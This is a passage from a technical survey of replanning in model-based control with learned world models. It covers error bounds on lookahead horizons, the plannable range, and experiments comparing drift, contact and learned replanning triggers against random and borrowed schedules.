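Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to wrong labels in the released training data. The data record the agent's position both in camera frames and as stored coordinates. According to the frames, any given action carries the agent twice as far as the coordinates indicate. DINO-WM learned both relationships, and its error on held-out data looked normal. During planning, it predicted that actions would move the agent half as far as they did, and the failing plans used actions that were too large.

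Training the model further on corrected coordinates raised success from 0.39 to 0.82 and cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. The same extra training on the original coordinates brought success to only 0.42, on a smaller set of 50 problems, so the gain came from the correction. The round-trip check raised success to 0.76 without anyone having to know about the error.

An ensemble did less well, reaching a success rate of 0.61 when Tian and colleagues penalised plans on which its five predictors disagreed. The extra predictors may have learned the same mistake from the same wrong coordinates.

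On Wall, the model's predicted costs became less reliable for comparing candidates as the search went on. At iteration 10, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By iteration 20, the share was 44%, probably because the remaining candidates were so similar that the model's errors made up most of the differences in their predicted costs. With the round-trip check, the share at iteration 20 was still 80%.

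More accurate prediction didn't necessarily help either. Recalculating some of the TwoRoom model's internal statistics cut its error on held-out data by more than 80%, but the adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%.

### Checking before acting and after new observations

A lookahead check that reruns the whole plan through the same deterministic model before the agent moves repeats the original errors exactly, so the gap between the two predictions is zero. At that stage, the agent can learn something only from a source with partly different errors, such as a second model or a round-trip check.

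After the agent moves, it observes some of the effects of its model's errors. Suppose the delivery robot's model has the Wall error, so each command moves the robot twice as far as predicted. The robot's goal is 10 metres ahead, and it loses 1 point for every metre it misses by. It plans five moves of 2 metres each, which would actually take it 20 metres.

| Moves made | Actual position | Predicted end of the plan | Gap |
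|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 1 | 4 m | 12 m | 2 |
| 2 | 8 m | 14 m | 4 |
| 3 | 12 m | 16 m | 6 |

From the start, the plan is set to miss by 10 metres, but the gap includes only the error so far because the model still gets every remaining move wrong. With a threshold of 4, the robot doesn't replan until after the third move, when it is already 2 metres past its goal.

If the agent replanned after every move and spread the remaining distance evenly over the remaining moves, it would stop at 4, 7, 9 and 10 metres. It would reach the goal without finding out that its model was wrong.

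In experiments, replanning from new observations has fixed many failures on navigation tasks. Yin and colleagues let the agent make up to three plans per episode. It finished each plan before making the next one from a new observation. On Wall and PointMaze, the standard search failed in 179 of 600 episodes after the first plan and in 33 after the third. On Push-T, failures with one of the models fell only from 23 to 19 of 150. These agents replanned without a trigger, so the results don't show whether a lookahead check would have triggered replanning at the right time.

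Tian and colleagues' remedy also mattered less on Wall when the agent could replan. By the second plan, CEM's success rate was 0.88 without the round-trip check and 0.89 with it. That test's standard settings stop each search after 10 iterations, before the plans get worse. On Cube, where the arm may already have dropped the cube in the wrong place, the remedy still raised the success rate from 0.70 to 0.81.

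Replanning can also lower success. In *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* (2026), replanning after every block of actions instead of every five blocks cut CEM's average success from 61.5% to 40.5% under a fixed planning budget. Boney and colleagues suggest a possible reason. If each search starts from the previous solution, frequent replanning amounts to one very long search, which has more chances to exploit the model's errors. But in the 2026 experiment, starting each search afresh lowered success further, to 34.0%, so that can't be the whole explanation.

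## How far ahead should the check look?

A lookahead check simulates k steps with the world model, then uses the value function to estimate the return from there. If k is small, the result depends mostly on the value function, which may be wrong. As k grows, the result comes to depend mostly on the model, whose errors build up with each step.

### A bound on the error

Suppose every reward is between 0 and 1, and the agent knows the reward for each state and action. Let e be the model's error per step, measured as total variation, so the probability the model gives to any event in the next state, such as the robot being in the corridor, is within e of the true one. Each further step adds at most e to the error, so after i steps the probabilities are off by at most i·e.

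The predicted reward i steps ahead can then be wrong by at most i·e. The first reward (i = 0) has no error, because the agent observes its current state. The rollout can also end in the wrong state, which changes the final value by at most k·e·M, where M is the largest value the value function can return. Even in the right state, the value function can be wrong by up to v. With discounting, the error in the check's total is at most

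$$e\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} i\,\gamma^i \;+\; \gamma^k\,(k\,e\,M + v).$$

*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) uses the same terms to bound how much reward an agent can lose by planning k steps ahead. The bound multiplies them by 2/(1 − γ^k). The 2 is there because the model can overestimate the value of the plan the agent chooses and underestimate the value of the best one. The factor 1/(1 − γ^k) accounts for the same errors in every later plan.

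With γ = 0.95, M = 20 and v = 3, the bound on a single check is:

| Steps simulated (k) | Model error 0.002 | Model error 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 3.18 |
| 20 | 1.56 | 3.51 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 3.74 |

Each extra step lowers the bound with the better model but raises it with the worse one. With the worse model, the agent would do best to skip the rollout and use the value function alone.

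There is no best length in between because M = 20 is the most an agent could ever collect, 1/(1 − γ). In that case the bound simplifies to

$$\gamma^k\, v + (1-\gamma^k)\,\frac{\gamma\, e}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

a weighted average of the value function's error and the error of an endless rollout, which is 380e here. Longer rollouts help if 380e is less than 3, so the model's error per step has to be below about 0.008. If no state is worth more than 10, a middle length can be best. With M = 10 and e = 0.01, the bound is lowest at 11 or 12 steps, where it is 2.72.

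A designer can't use this formula to find the right k for a real robot. Total variation treats a near miss as a complete miss, so a model that always predicts one exact position and is always a millimetre off has an error of 1, the maximum. The formula also assumes the same error limit at every step, whereas a learned model often gets worse as its rollout moves into unfamiliar states. And it limits the error in the lookahead value, not in the gap. If the plan's predicted value contains the same error, the two errors cancel when the gap is computed.

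### Worse models favour shorter plans

A planner also has reason not to look far ahead when its model was learned from little data. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied agents that plan with a lower discount factor than the one used to evaluate them. A discount factor of γ corresponds to a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so lowering it from 0.95 to 0.9 shortens the horizon from about 20 steps to 10.

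They attribute the benefit of a lower γ to less overfitting. When γ is 0, only the immediate reward matters, so unless there are ties, one policy is best whatever the model predicts about later states. As γ approaches 1, almost any policy could be best under some model. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be best. The planner then has more policies to choose from, and errors in the model are more likely to make a bad one look best.

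For rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, the planner's loss is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)} \;+\; \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}} .$$

Here γ_eval is the discount factor used to judge the agent, and n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be best. The first term is the loss from being short-sighted, which shrinks as γ rises towards γ_eval. The second is the loss from the model's errors, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The bound is very loose. With γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the first term alone allows a loss of 90 when the most an agent could collect is 100.

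The experiments agree with its general shape. On 1,000 random problems with ten states each, the best planning discount factor rose as the agent got more data, but on average stayed well below the true 0.99. Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern with UCT, a planner that builds a search tree from simulated trajectories. A medium search depth always scored best, and the best depth increased as the number of trajectories rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

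Overfitting of this kind comes from searching over many plans, but a lookahead check scores only one. A check might therefore be able to look further ahead than the planner did, although nobody seems to have tested this. The check would still repeat any errors that made the planner choose that plan.

For planners with learned models, the best horizon is often fairly short. *HaM-World* (2026) reports that its planner did best when looking 6 to 14 steps ahead on four simulated control tasks. With 20 steps, planning took three to five times as long as with the usual six, and scores on three of the tasks fell by 9% to 86%. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024), which used rollouts to train value functions, found that the gains from longer rollouts can shrink even when the model is perfect.

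A single horizon may not suit every state. The method in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) learns how much model error builds up around each state and sets the horizon accordingly. Some language-model agents also vary how far they look ahead. The delivery robot could use long rollouts in corridors it knows well and short ones in a new wing.

### The plannable range

Alrasheed and colleagues measured how far away a target can be before short rollouts stop being useful. They used Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer. Each world model combined a small trained predictor with a frozen visual encoder, a network that turns images into features and receives no further training. The five encoders were V-JEPA 2, V-JEPA 2.1, VideoMAEv2, VideoPrism and DINOv2.

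The test starts partway through a successful demonstration by an expert program. The world model simulates the expert's next five steps and 100 random five-step alternatives. The target is the image the expert reached some number of steps later, and each sequence's score is based on how close its best predicted state comes to that target. The expert percentile is the share of random sequences that score better than the expert's, so 0 is perfect and 50 is no better than chance. The plannable range is the number of steps to the furthest tested target with an average percentile of 10 or lower.

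The range was ten steps for V-JEPA 2.1 and DINOv2 and five for the other three encoders. The expert needed 16 to 53 steps to finish the tasks. Making the predictor 81 times larger improved its predictions but didn't extend the range. Training on longer rollouts helped only up to five steps.

Simulating further did extend it. These are the expert percentiles for V-JEPA 2.1 on four door and drawer tasks:

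| Steps simulated | Target 5 steps away | Target 10 steps away | Target 20 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 32.9 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 15.7 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The predictor was trained on five-step rollouts, but with twenty-step rollouts it still ranked the expert's actions above every random alternative. Random actions are easy to beat, though. When Alrasheed and colleagues compared the expert's actions with slightly altered copies instead, the percentile for twenty-step rollouts was 12.3, just outside their limit.

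They then replaced the world model with the simulator itself, which predicts every outcome exactly, and scored plans by the true distance of the hand and objects from the target. The planner still simulated five steps and replanned after each one. It succeeded in 92% of episodes when targets were five steps ahead, but in only 41% when they were twenty steps ahead, almost the same as the learned model's 40%.

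The bound's e was zero in this test, so all the remaining error came from using the distance to the target in place of the value function. That distance ignores how the arm has to get there. To pick up an object, the arm may first have to move away from where the object should end up, and a five-step rollout that ends during this detour gets a bad score.

A better estimate of the remaining distance can help as much as a longer rollout. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026), a LeWM model reached 94% of goals 25 steps away in the navigation task TwoRoom, but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Its predictions were still good 75 steps ahead. The problem was the distance between image features, which stopped rising with true distance at about 80 units and began to fall beyond about 120. Moving away from a distant goal could therefore improve the score.

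Singh replaced this distance with a small network that estimates how many steps apart two images are. Success rose to 98% at both distances, although the planner still simulated only 25 steps. At equal true distances, the network's estimates were 24% higher for pairs of points on opposite sides of the dividing wall than for pairs in the same room, so it had learned something about the detour through the door.

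This doesn't always work so well. On the weights released by LeWM's developers, whose predictions were less accurate, a similar network raised success on distant goals from 14% to only 34%, while a simpler score based on position reached 70%. On Meta-World, Alrasheed and colleagues found that learned scores did no better than plain feature distance.

### Harm beyond the horizon

A short check can therefore predict every step correctly and still miss a problem. If the value function ignores obstacles, as in the closed-door example, the delivery robot may find the obstacle too late to respond.

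Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state irrecoverable if harm has not yet happened but no sequence of actions can prevent it. Their example is a car that is too close to a pedestrian to stop. They assume that harm always follows such a state within some fixed number of steps, which for a car is the time it takes to brake to a halt. An agent with an accurate model then has to look at least that far ahead.

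Suppose a heavy delivery robot moves five squares per step and can reduce its speed by only one square each step, so it needs 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 squares to stop. It plans to keep going at full speed, but a cart is blocking the corridor 12 squares ahead. A two-step check covers 10 squares and misses the collision. At the next check, the robot is 7 squares from the cart and finds the collision too late to stop. A three-step check covers 15 squares, so it would have found the collision one step earlier, when the robot still had room to brake.

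The robot could also use a value function that gives irrecoverable states a very low value. Even a one-step check would then have worked, because its rollout ends in such a state, 7 squares from the cart at full speed. But someone still has to choose how far ahead the value function should look. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trained networks to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would fail within the next 1, 10, 25 or 50 steps, and used the predictions to correct its actions. The shortest horizon missed failures that took several steps to develop. The longest was harder to learn and could make the robot too cautious. The 25-step version gave the most consistent results.

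*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested a monitor that steps in when it predicts that a car won't be able to complete its mission. This trigger uses predicted feasibility, not a value gap. With horizons of one or two steps, the monitor reacted too late. Longer horizons let it act earlier, but on fault-free drives, its rate of wrongly rejected actions rose from 1% with one step to 11% with six, then fell to 2% with eight.

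### Feedback and nearby subgoals

New observations don't make up for a horizon that is too short. In the Meta-World experiments, observing the result of each step raised the success rate by 16 percentage points with thirty-step rollouts, but by only 7 with five-step rollouts. Observations correct the estimate of where the arm is, but a planner using five-step rollouts still has to compare nearby states with a distant goal.

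The thirty-step planner used six times as much computation. When Alrasheed and colleagues cut its candidate plans from 100 to 17 to make up for this, it still succeeded in 47% of episodes, compared with 30% for the five-step planner. On these tasks, looking further ahead helped more than considering more plans.

Nearby subgoals helped most. With five-step rollouts and targets always five steps ahead, success rose from 30% to 76%. Of the 320 episodes, 146 changed from failure to success and none changed from success to failure. In a smaller test, an untrained predictor with the same subgoals succeeded in 0.8% of episodes, so the subgoals weren't enough without a working model. Nearby subgoals also let the arm go longer between observations. On four variants of the training tasks, it succeeded more than 90% of the time with up to ten steps between observations, but failed with 25.

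These subgoals came from an expert's solution to the same episode, which an agent doesn't normally have. The planner in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) makes its own subgoals. It uses a coarse model to plan a few large steps towards the goal, then a finer model to plan the individual movements needed to reach the first predicted state. Planning this way raised success from 0% to 70% on a physical robot arm that had to pick up a cup and place it elsewhere, and from 17% to 61% on Push-T problems with goals 75 steps away.

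Within its plannable range, a world model can also choose between actions that another system proposes. Alrasheed and colleagues used a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. At each step, this model proposed eight action sequences. The world model simulated five steps of each and picked the one that came closest to a nearby subgoal. Success rose from 65% to 77%. On tasks with new objects or movements, it rose only from 2.5% to 6.2%, because the proposals rarely included a good one.

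An agent that plans with subgoals could run a short, detailed check on its way to the next subgoal. That check would miss a door that has closed further along the route, so the agent would also need to rerun the coarse plan from time to time to find out whether the subgoal is still worth reaching.

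## Is it the timing of replanning that helps, or only its frequency?

A check's horizon determines which problems it can detect, and its threshold determines how often the agent replans. Replanning more often usually helps, whatever prompts it, so an agent with a trigger may do well only because the trigger fires often. To show that the timing itself helps, researchers have to compare that agent with one that replans just as often, but at times not set by the trigger.

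### Event-triggered and self-triggered rules

A lookahead check is event-triggered, because it responds to new observations. A self-triggered rule instead sets the next replanning time when the agent plans. For example, the delivery robot might notice that its route crosses a busy junction at step four and decide, before it leaves, to replan there. It can then keep its camera off until the junction, but it will miss a trolley that appears at step two.

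A replanning rule that uses only the predictions stored with the plan is self-triggered, even if the agent evaluates it at every step, because nothing the agent observes can change the rule's results.

Control engineers usually want a trigger to come with a guarantee. Onoue and Hashimoto (2021), in *Learning-based Event-triggered MPC with Gaussian processes under terminal constraints*, provide one for a model learned by Gaussian process regression, which gives an error margin with each prediction. Their controller replans only when drift exceeds a threshold. They derive the threshold from a requirement called recursive feasibility, which means that if the controller can find a plan that ends in the target region now, it can also find one at the next step. They prove that if the model's uncertainty is small enough, this requirement holds and the system reaches the target region in finite time.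 Zhang and colleagues point out that they have no such limit on their learned model's error, so they compare triggers only by experiment.

### AdaReP's moving threshold

AdaReP, the drift trigger from Cheng and colleagues, is event-triggered, but its threshold changes as the agent acts. After each action, the agent does the following.

1. It measures drift, d. For planners that work from camera images, this is the distance between two vectors of image features.
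2. It estimates the sensitivity of its surroundings by dividing the distance the state just moved by the size of the action.
3. It averages the drift and the sensitivity over a short window of recent steps.
4. It uses the two averages to calculate the drift it will tolerate.
5. It replans if the current drift is above that tolerance or the plan has run out.

With z for the state, u for the action and bars for averages, the sensitivity estimate and the tolerance are

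$$\hat\ell_t = \frac{\lVert z_{t+1}-z_t\rVert}{\lVert u_t\rVert + c}, \qquad \varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_0\, e^{-\alpha_d\, \bar d_{t+1}}\, e^{-\alpha_\ell\, \bar\ell_t}.$$

The constant c is small and prevents division by almost zero. The designer picks the largest tolerance, ε₀, and the two weights α.

Rising drift brings the agent closer to the tolerance and also lowers the tolerance. Suppose the delivery robot has ε₀ = 1 metre and both weights equal to 1, and its drift and sensitivity are steady. If the sensitivity is close to 0, the robot replans once drift passes 0.57 metres. At a sensitivity of 1, the limit is 0.28 metres, and at 2, it is 0.12 metres.

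Cheng and colleagues illustrate sensitivity with a robot arm opening a door. Near the hinge, a small movement of the arm swings the door through a large angle, so the arm replans more often there than further out. Averaging windows of about 8 to 16 steps worked well. Shorter windows made the replanning erratic, and longer ones made it slow to react.

The estimate is only a proxy for the quantity in the theory, how much a small difference in state or action grows over one step. For example, a block that slides freely while the arm barely moves has a high estimated sensitivity, even if the model predicts the slide perfectly.

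### What the regret bounds say

Regret is the agent's cost minus the cost of the best plan it could have followed with perfect knowledge of the future. Cheng and colleagues prove upper limits on regret for three rules. Up to constant factors, each limit is

$$\sqrt{J_{\text{best}}\,B} + B,$$

where $J_{\text{best}}$ is the cost of that best plan. B depends on the rule:

$$\begin{aligned}
B_{\text{fixed interval}} &= m\,\Lambda_m^2\,E,\\
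B_{\text{fixed threshold}} &= \ell^2\left(E+\varepsilon E+\varepsilon^2 T\right),\\
B_{\text{AdaReP}} &= \ell^2 E+\frac{\varepsilon_0}{\alpha_\ell^2}\left(\varepsilon_0+\frac{1}{\alpha_d}\right)T.
\end{aligned}$$

Here E summarises the model's prediction errors over an episode of T steps, and m is the number of steps between plans. ℓ is the highest sensitivity at any one step, and Λₘ is the most a small difference can grow over a stretch of up to m steps.

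With a fixed interval, the main danger is errors that grow from step to step. If every difference grows by 20% per step, Λₘ is 1.2ᵐ, and replanning every six steps instead of every step multiplies B by about 37 for the same E. If differences shrink, B rises only in proportion to m.

A fixed threshold has a different weakness. The term ε²T accounts for the drift tolerated at every step, and in the proof, each step's tolerance is multiplied by that step's sensitivity. A threshold strict enough for the door's hinge will therefore cause unnecessary searches everywhere else.

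This is also why AdaReP's tolerance shrinks exponentially. The expression x·e^(−αx), where e is here the base of natural logarithms, has a maximum of 1/(eα) at x = 1/α. So sensitivity times tolerance never exceeds ε₀/(eα), however sensitive the surroundings become, whereas with a fixed threshold the product can grow without limit.

A designer can't use the bounds to decide how much computation to spend, because they are lowest when the tolerance is zero, which means replanning at every step. The bounds also assume that the planner always finds the best plan under its model, so in this theory replanning can only correct errors that come from bad predictions, not from a bad search.

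AdaReP's bound also holds only if drift is large whenever the stored plan's prediction errors are large, including errors about steps the agent hasn't taken yet. The robot on its way to the locked door doesn't meet this condition, because its drift stays at zero while its prediction about the door is wrong.

### What AdaReP saved

Cheng and colleagues tested AdaReP on RoboDesk, a set of seven simulated tasks such as pushing a button or opening a drawer, with two video-prediction models. They tuned each replanning rule so that its success rate was at most 2 percentage points below the rate for replanning at every step, then counted the planner's calls to the model. AdaReP made 59.2% fewer calls than every-step replanning with one model and 34.9% fewer with the other. It also made fewer calls than the fixed intervals and fixed thresholds they tried, whose best settings differed from task to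 task. AdaReP has more settings to tune than either, which may explain part of its lead.

On 30 simulated control tasks with TD-MPC2, it cut calls by 54.5% and computing time by about half, with nearly the same average score.

On the physical arm, AdaReP succeeded in 36 of 50 trials, and replanning at every step succeeded in 34. AdaReP ran fewer searches on every task, from 83% fewer for sliding a T-shaped block to 91% fewer for opening a door to a right angle. The task-by-task results for the arm compare AdaReP only with replanning at every step. Replanning at every sixth step would also have cut searches by 83%, and it might have done just as well.

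Measured drift also depends on how the agent measures it. When Cheng and colleagues added noise or blur to the predicted images, the image features stopped matching the observations even though the underlying predictions were perfect. The trigger went off needlessly and much of the saving disappeared, although success rates held up.

### More frequent plans or more searching?

Zhang and colleagues designed their block-pushing study to separate timing from frequency, and frequency from search effort. They trained ten models and ran each on the same 64 tasks. In every task, a round pusher has 35 steps to move a T-shaped block until it covers more than 95% of its goal area.

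Every-step replanning beat replanning every four steps with all ten models, by 33.7 tasks to 16.8 on average, but it also ran about four times as many searches. To even this out, Zhang and colleagues gave the slower schedules bigger searches, so that every schedule used about the same number of model predictions per step:

| Schedule | 576 per step | 1,152 per step | 2,304 per step | 2,304 per step, as extra search rounds |
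|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replan at every step | 12.5 | 25.5 | 33.7 | not run |
| Replan every two steps | 16.2 | 29.4 | 26.9 | not run |
| Replan every four steps | 16.8 | 23.6 | 23.5 | 34.2 |

In the first three columns of results, the planner used the extra predictions to consider more candidate plans. There was no clear difference between replanning at every step and every four steps at the two smaller budgets, but replanning at every step did clearly better at the largest. In the last column, the planner kept its usual 32 candidates but refined them over eight rounds instead of two, and replanning every four steps did as well as replanning at every step.

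The difference between 34.2 and 33.7 has a 95% interval from −5.5 to +6.7 tasks, so either schedule could be several tasks better. Zhang and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison in advance. They also didn't run eight rounds at every step, which might have beaten both schedules.

On their laptop, a search took about 19 milliseconds with two rounds and 77 with eight, so four short searches take about as long as one long one. Either search fits within the 100 milliseconds between actions, but on a slower processor the long one might not.

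A second experiment supports the idea that much of the benefit comes from searching. Zhang and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts every outcome exactly. The planner then solved 60 tasks when it replanned at every step and 42 when it replanned every four steps. This loss of 18 tasks is about the same as the learned model's loss of 17, even though the simulator made no prediction errors for a new plan to correct. Each new plan must have helped in other ways, by adding another search and by letting the planner plan a little further ahead as the block moved. AdaReP's regret bounds leave out the benefit of another search because they assume a perfect search.

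### Triggers against borrowed schedules

Zhang and colleagues tested four triggers on the same tasks. None of them estimates the value of the plan.

- **Drift** calls for a new plan when the observed positions are too far from the predicted ones. Its threshold is fixed, unlike AdaReP's.
- **Current contact** goes off when the pusher has come within touching distance of the block, or left it, since the agent made its plan.
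- **Disagreement** goes off when the model's three ensemble members made different predictions for the coming step.
- **Predicted contact** goes off when the model expects the pusher to touch the block or come away from it around the coming step.

The first two are event-triggered and the others are self-triggered. The agent also replans after at most six steps, because its plans contain six actions.

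Zhang and colleagues compared each trigger with a control that replanned at random moments, with the probability adjusted to match the trigger's replanning rate. No trigger clearly solved more tasks than its random control at the thresholds they had chosen in advance, but some did at lower thresholds. A drift trigger set at the middle of its usual range solved 27.1 tasks, compared with 22.2 for random replanning at the same rate.

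This drift trigger could have gained its lead just by concentrating its plans at the start of the episode, whatever was happening to the block. Most successes came early. With every-step replanning, 27.4 of the 33.7 had happened by step 10. During those first ten steps, the trigger replanned on 52% of steps and the random control on 40%.

They therefore added a control that borrows its schedule. They recorded the steps at which the trigger replanned on each task, then ran every task with the schedule from a different one. Across the 64 tasks, this control makes exactly as many plans as the trigger at every step of the episode, but the moments no longer have anything to do with the task in hand. They repeated the shuffle 20 times. These are the average numbers of tasks solved:

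| Trigger | Plans per step | With the trigger | Random timing | Borrowed schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 0.23 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 19.0 |
| Disagreement | 0.23 | 17.7 | 16.1 | 17.6 |
| Predicted contact | 0.34 | 19.7 | 21.4 | 21.3 |
| Current contact | 0.26 | 20.1 | 17.4 | 22.8 |
| Drift, lower threshold | 0.36 | 27.1 | 22.2 | 27.1 |
| Predicted contact, lower threshold | 0.63 | 33.0 | 29.1 | 31.5 |

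The drift trigger with the lower threshold solved 4.9 more tasks than random timing, and so did its borrowed schedules. Across all 13 combinations of trigger and threshold, no trigger clearly solved more tasks than its borrowed schedules. The current-contact trigger did worse than its borrowed schedules with all ten models, but with this many comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

Replanning when contact was predicted didn't solve more tasks. This is perhaps the most surprising result, because it seems sensible to look again just before the pusher touches the block. The trigger did go off at the right moments, calling for a new plan on 88% of the steps where contact began or ended, at the threshold chosen in advance.

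### What the intervals leave open

For all 13 settings, the 95% intervals exclude a lead of more than 3.8 tasks out of 64 over the borrowed schedules. That is about 6 percentage points, roughly what the agent gained by replanning every four steps instead of every six. A smaller benefit could still exist. For instance, the disagreement trigger got the block slightly closer to its goal than the borrowed schedules did, by 0.9 percentage points of coverage, but the difference fell just short of significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

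Some of the settings also made it hard to tell whether the triggers helped. At the threshold chosen in advance, drift prompted only 37% of the drift trigger's plans, and the six-step limit prompted the rest.

Zhang and colleagues suggest three reasons why timing mattered so little, though they tested none of them. The tasks were all short pushes from similar positions, so a good moment to replan on one task was probably a good moment on the next. Nothing unexpected happened during an episode. The standard two-round search was weak enough that an extra one helped at almost any time.

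The similarity of the tasks could matter a lot. Suppose a trolley blocks the delivery robot's corridor on every trip. If it always appears at step three, a schedule borrowed from yesterday's trip replans at the right moment. If it is equally likely to appear at any of the six steps, yesterday's schedule is right only one time in six, and a trigger that reacts to the trolley should do much better. The block-pushing simulator had no sudden changes of this kind, so the study provides little evidence about triggers that react to them. Such changes are a main reason for having a lookahead check.

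Zhang and colleagues also didn't try the obvious alternative to a trigger, a schedule that replans often for the first ten steps and rarely after that.

### Why the two studies are compatible

Cheng and colleagues asked how much computation an agent can save without doing worse than if it replanned at every step. Zhang and colleagues asked whether the timing of replanning matters when its frequency is held fixed. A trigger can save a lot of computation without hurting performance even if its timing doesn't help.

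This happened in the pushing study itself. With its lowest threshold, the drift trigger planned on 56% of steps and solved 31.5 tasks, only about two fewer than replanning at every step. That 44% reduction in planning, with a small loss in tasks solved, is much like what AdaReP achieved. But the borrowed schedules solved 31.1 tasks, so nearly all of this result came from how often the agent replanned and how it spread its plans over the episode.

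The same might be true of AdaReP. Cheng and colleagues compared it with fixed intervals on RoboDesk, but an uneven schedule can beat an even one without reacting to anything. In the pushing study, the drift trigger that solved 27.1 tasks solved about 5 more than fixed intervals at the same rate, and the borrowed schedules did equally well. But AdaReP's tolerance responds to sensitivity, which no trigger in the pushing study measured, and its planner and models were different. Only a test of AdaReP against its own shuffled schedules would settle this.

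The value trigger from Guo and colleagues needs the same test. It beat both drift and fixed intervals on Hopper, but nobody has compared it with borrowed schedules. A lookahead check would be easy to test this way in a simulator, because the designer only has to record when it triggers a replan and replay those times on other tasks.

### Learning when to replan

A designer can let the agent learn when a new plan is worth computing, instead of choosing a quantity and a threshold. Bøhn, Gros and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization of the Model Predictive Control Meta-Parameters Through Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a simulated cart that had to swing up a pendulum and balance it. The controller's model overestimated the combined weight of the cart and pendulum by 36%. At each step, a small network gave the probability of computing a new plan. Between plans, a simple feedback rule steered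 the cart back towards the predicted path. The training reward included a penalty for each new plan, which was larger for longer horizons.

The network learned to replan at several steps in a row and then keep a plan for much longer, with an average of about four steps between plans. The trained system used 36% less processing time than the best standard controller, which replanned at every step, and controlled the pendulum 18.4% better. The authors' explanation is that the controller's plans are better from some states than from others, because it looks at most 40 steps ahead and a full swing-up takes more than 100. The network had apparently learned to recognise the good plans and keep them.

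When Bøhn and colleagues replaced the learned trigger with a plan every four steps, total cost rose by 35%. This is the best evidence here that timing can matter when the amount of computation stays the same. The 35% probably overstates the effect, because they kept the feedback rule and horizon that they had trained together with the trigger. The cart also received a new target position every 50 steps in every episode. A schedule copied from another episode would also have had plans near those steps, so it might have done better than an evenly spaced one.

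Honda, Yonetani and colleagues (2023), in *When to Replan?*, trained a network to decide when a simulated mobile robot should compute a new route. A separate controller steered the robot around nearby obstacles. At every step, the network estimated the value of replanning and the value of carrying on, and chose the option with the higher value. Its choice is a learned version of the comparison in the interruption theorem, made without simulating any steps.

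On a map with 16 pillars, the robot reached its goal in 77 of 100 trips with the learned trigger, 70 when it replanned every second, and 64 when it replanned only after getting stuck. It planned 2,577, 3,076 and 739 new routes, respectively. The learned trigger therefore did at least as well as the timer with fewer new routes, but with only 100 trips per method, the seven extra successes could easily be luck.

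With a route planner that relies on random sampling, the ranking of the methods changed. Replanning only when stuck succeeded in 65 trips with 661 new routes, while the learned trigger succeeded in 58 trips with 2,801. Honda and colleagues suggest that the trigger was harder to learn because this planner can return different routes from the same spot. The robot also had no safeguard, such as fortified rollout, to keep the old route when the new one was worse.

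### Planning only in unfamiliar states

An agent can also do without a stored plan between searches. Goh, Yang and Luan (2026), in *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, trained a small network to imitate TD-MPC2's planner. At each step, a gate decides whether to use the network's action or run the planner. The gate measures how far the current state is from those the network usually visits:

$$g(z) = (z-\bar z)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\bar z).$$

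Here $\bar z$ is the average of those states and Σ is their covariance, so a deviation counts for less in directions where the states normally vary a lot. The agent plans when the result is above a threshold. The network takes about 0.4 milliseconds and the planner about 26, so computing time depends almost entirely on the share of steps at which the agent plans.

Goh and colleagues tested 103 tasks from four collections and compared the gate with schedules that ran the planner on a fixed share of steps. These results pair settings with similar average times per step:

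| Tasks | Planning at every step | Gate | Fixed schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl, score out of 1,000 | 820 (27.3 ms) | 785 (6.5 ms) | 743 (6.6 ms) |
| ManiSkill2, success | 65% (45.9 ms) | 47% (23.3 ms) | 42% (22.3 ms) |
| Meta-World, success | 84% (26.9 ms) | 85% (9.8 ms) | 86% (10.7 ms) |
| MyoSuite, success | 40% (35.5 ms) | 38% (19.8 ms) | 45% (19.3 ms) |

The gate did better on DMControl, a set of simulated movement tasks, at every speed where the two methods could be compared. On ManiSkill2, a set of object-handling tasks, the margins of error are around 50 percentage points, so the difference there means little. Meta-World's tasks didn't need the planner, since the network alone succeeded 87% of the time. On MyoSuite, which simulates human muscles and joints, planning on a fixed 10% of steps was enough to match the full planner. At one of its higher thresholds, the gate still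 planned on 60% of steps and did no better.

The MyoSuite result shows the weakness of using unfamiliarity as a trigger. A state can be unusual without being difficult, and the gate then runs the planner unnecessarily. Goh and colleagues reduced this problem in a second version, which counted a state as familiar only if the network had earned at least as much reward there as the planner usually did at that point in the task. On MyoSuite, this version reached a 39% success rate at 15.7 milliseconds per step, while the original took 31.4 milliseconds per step to reach the same rate.

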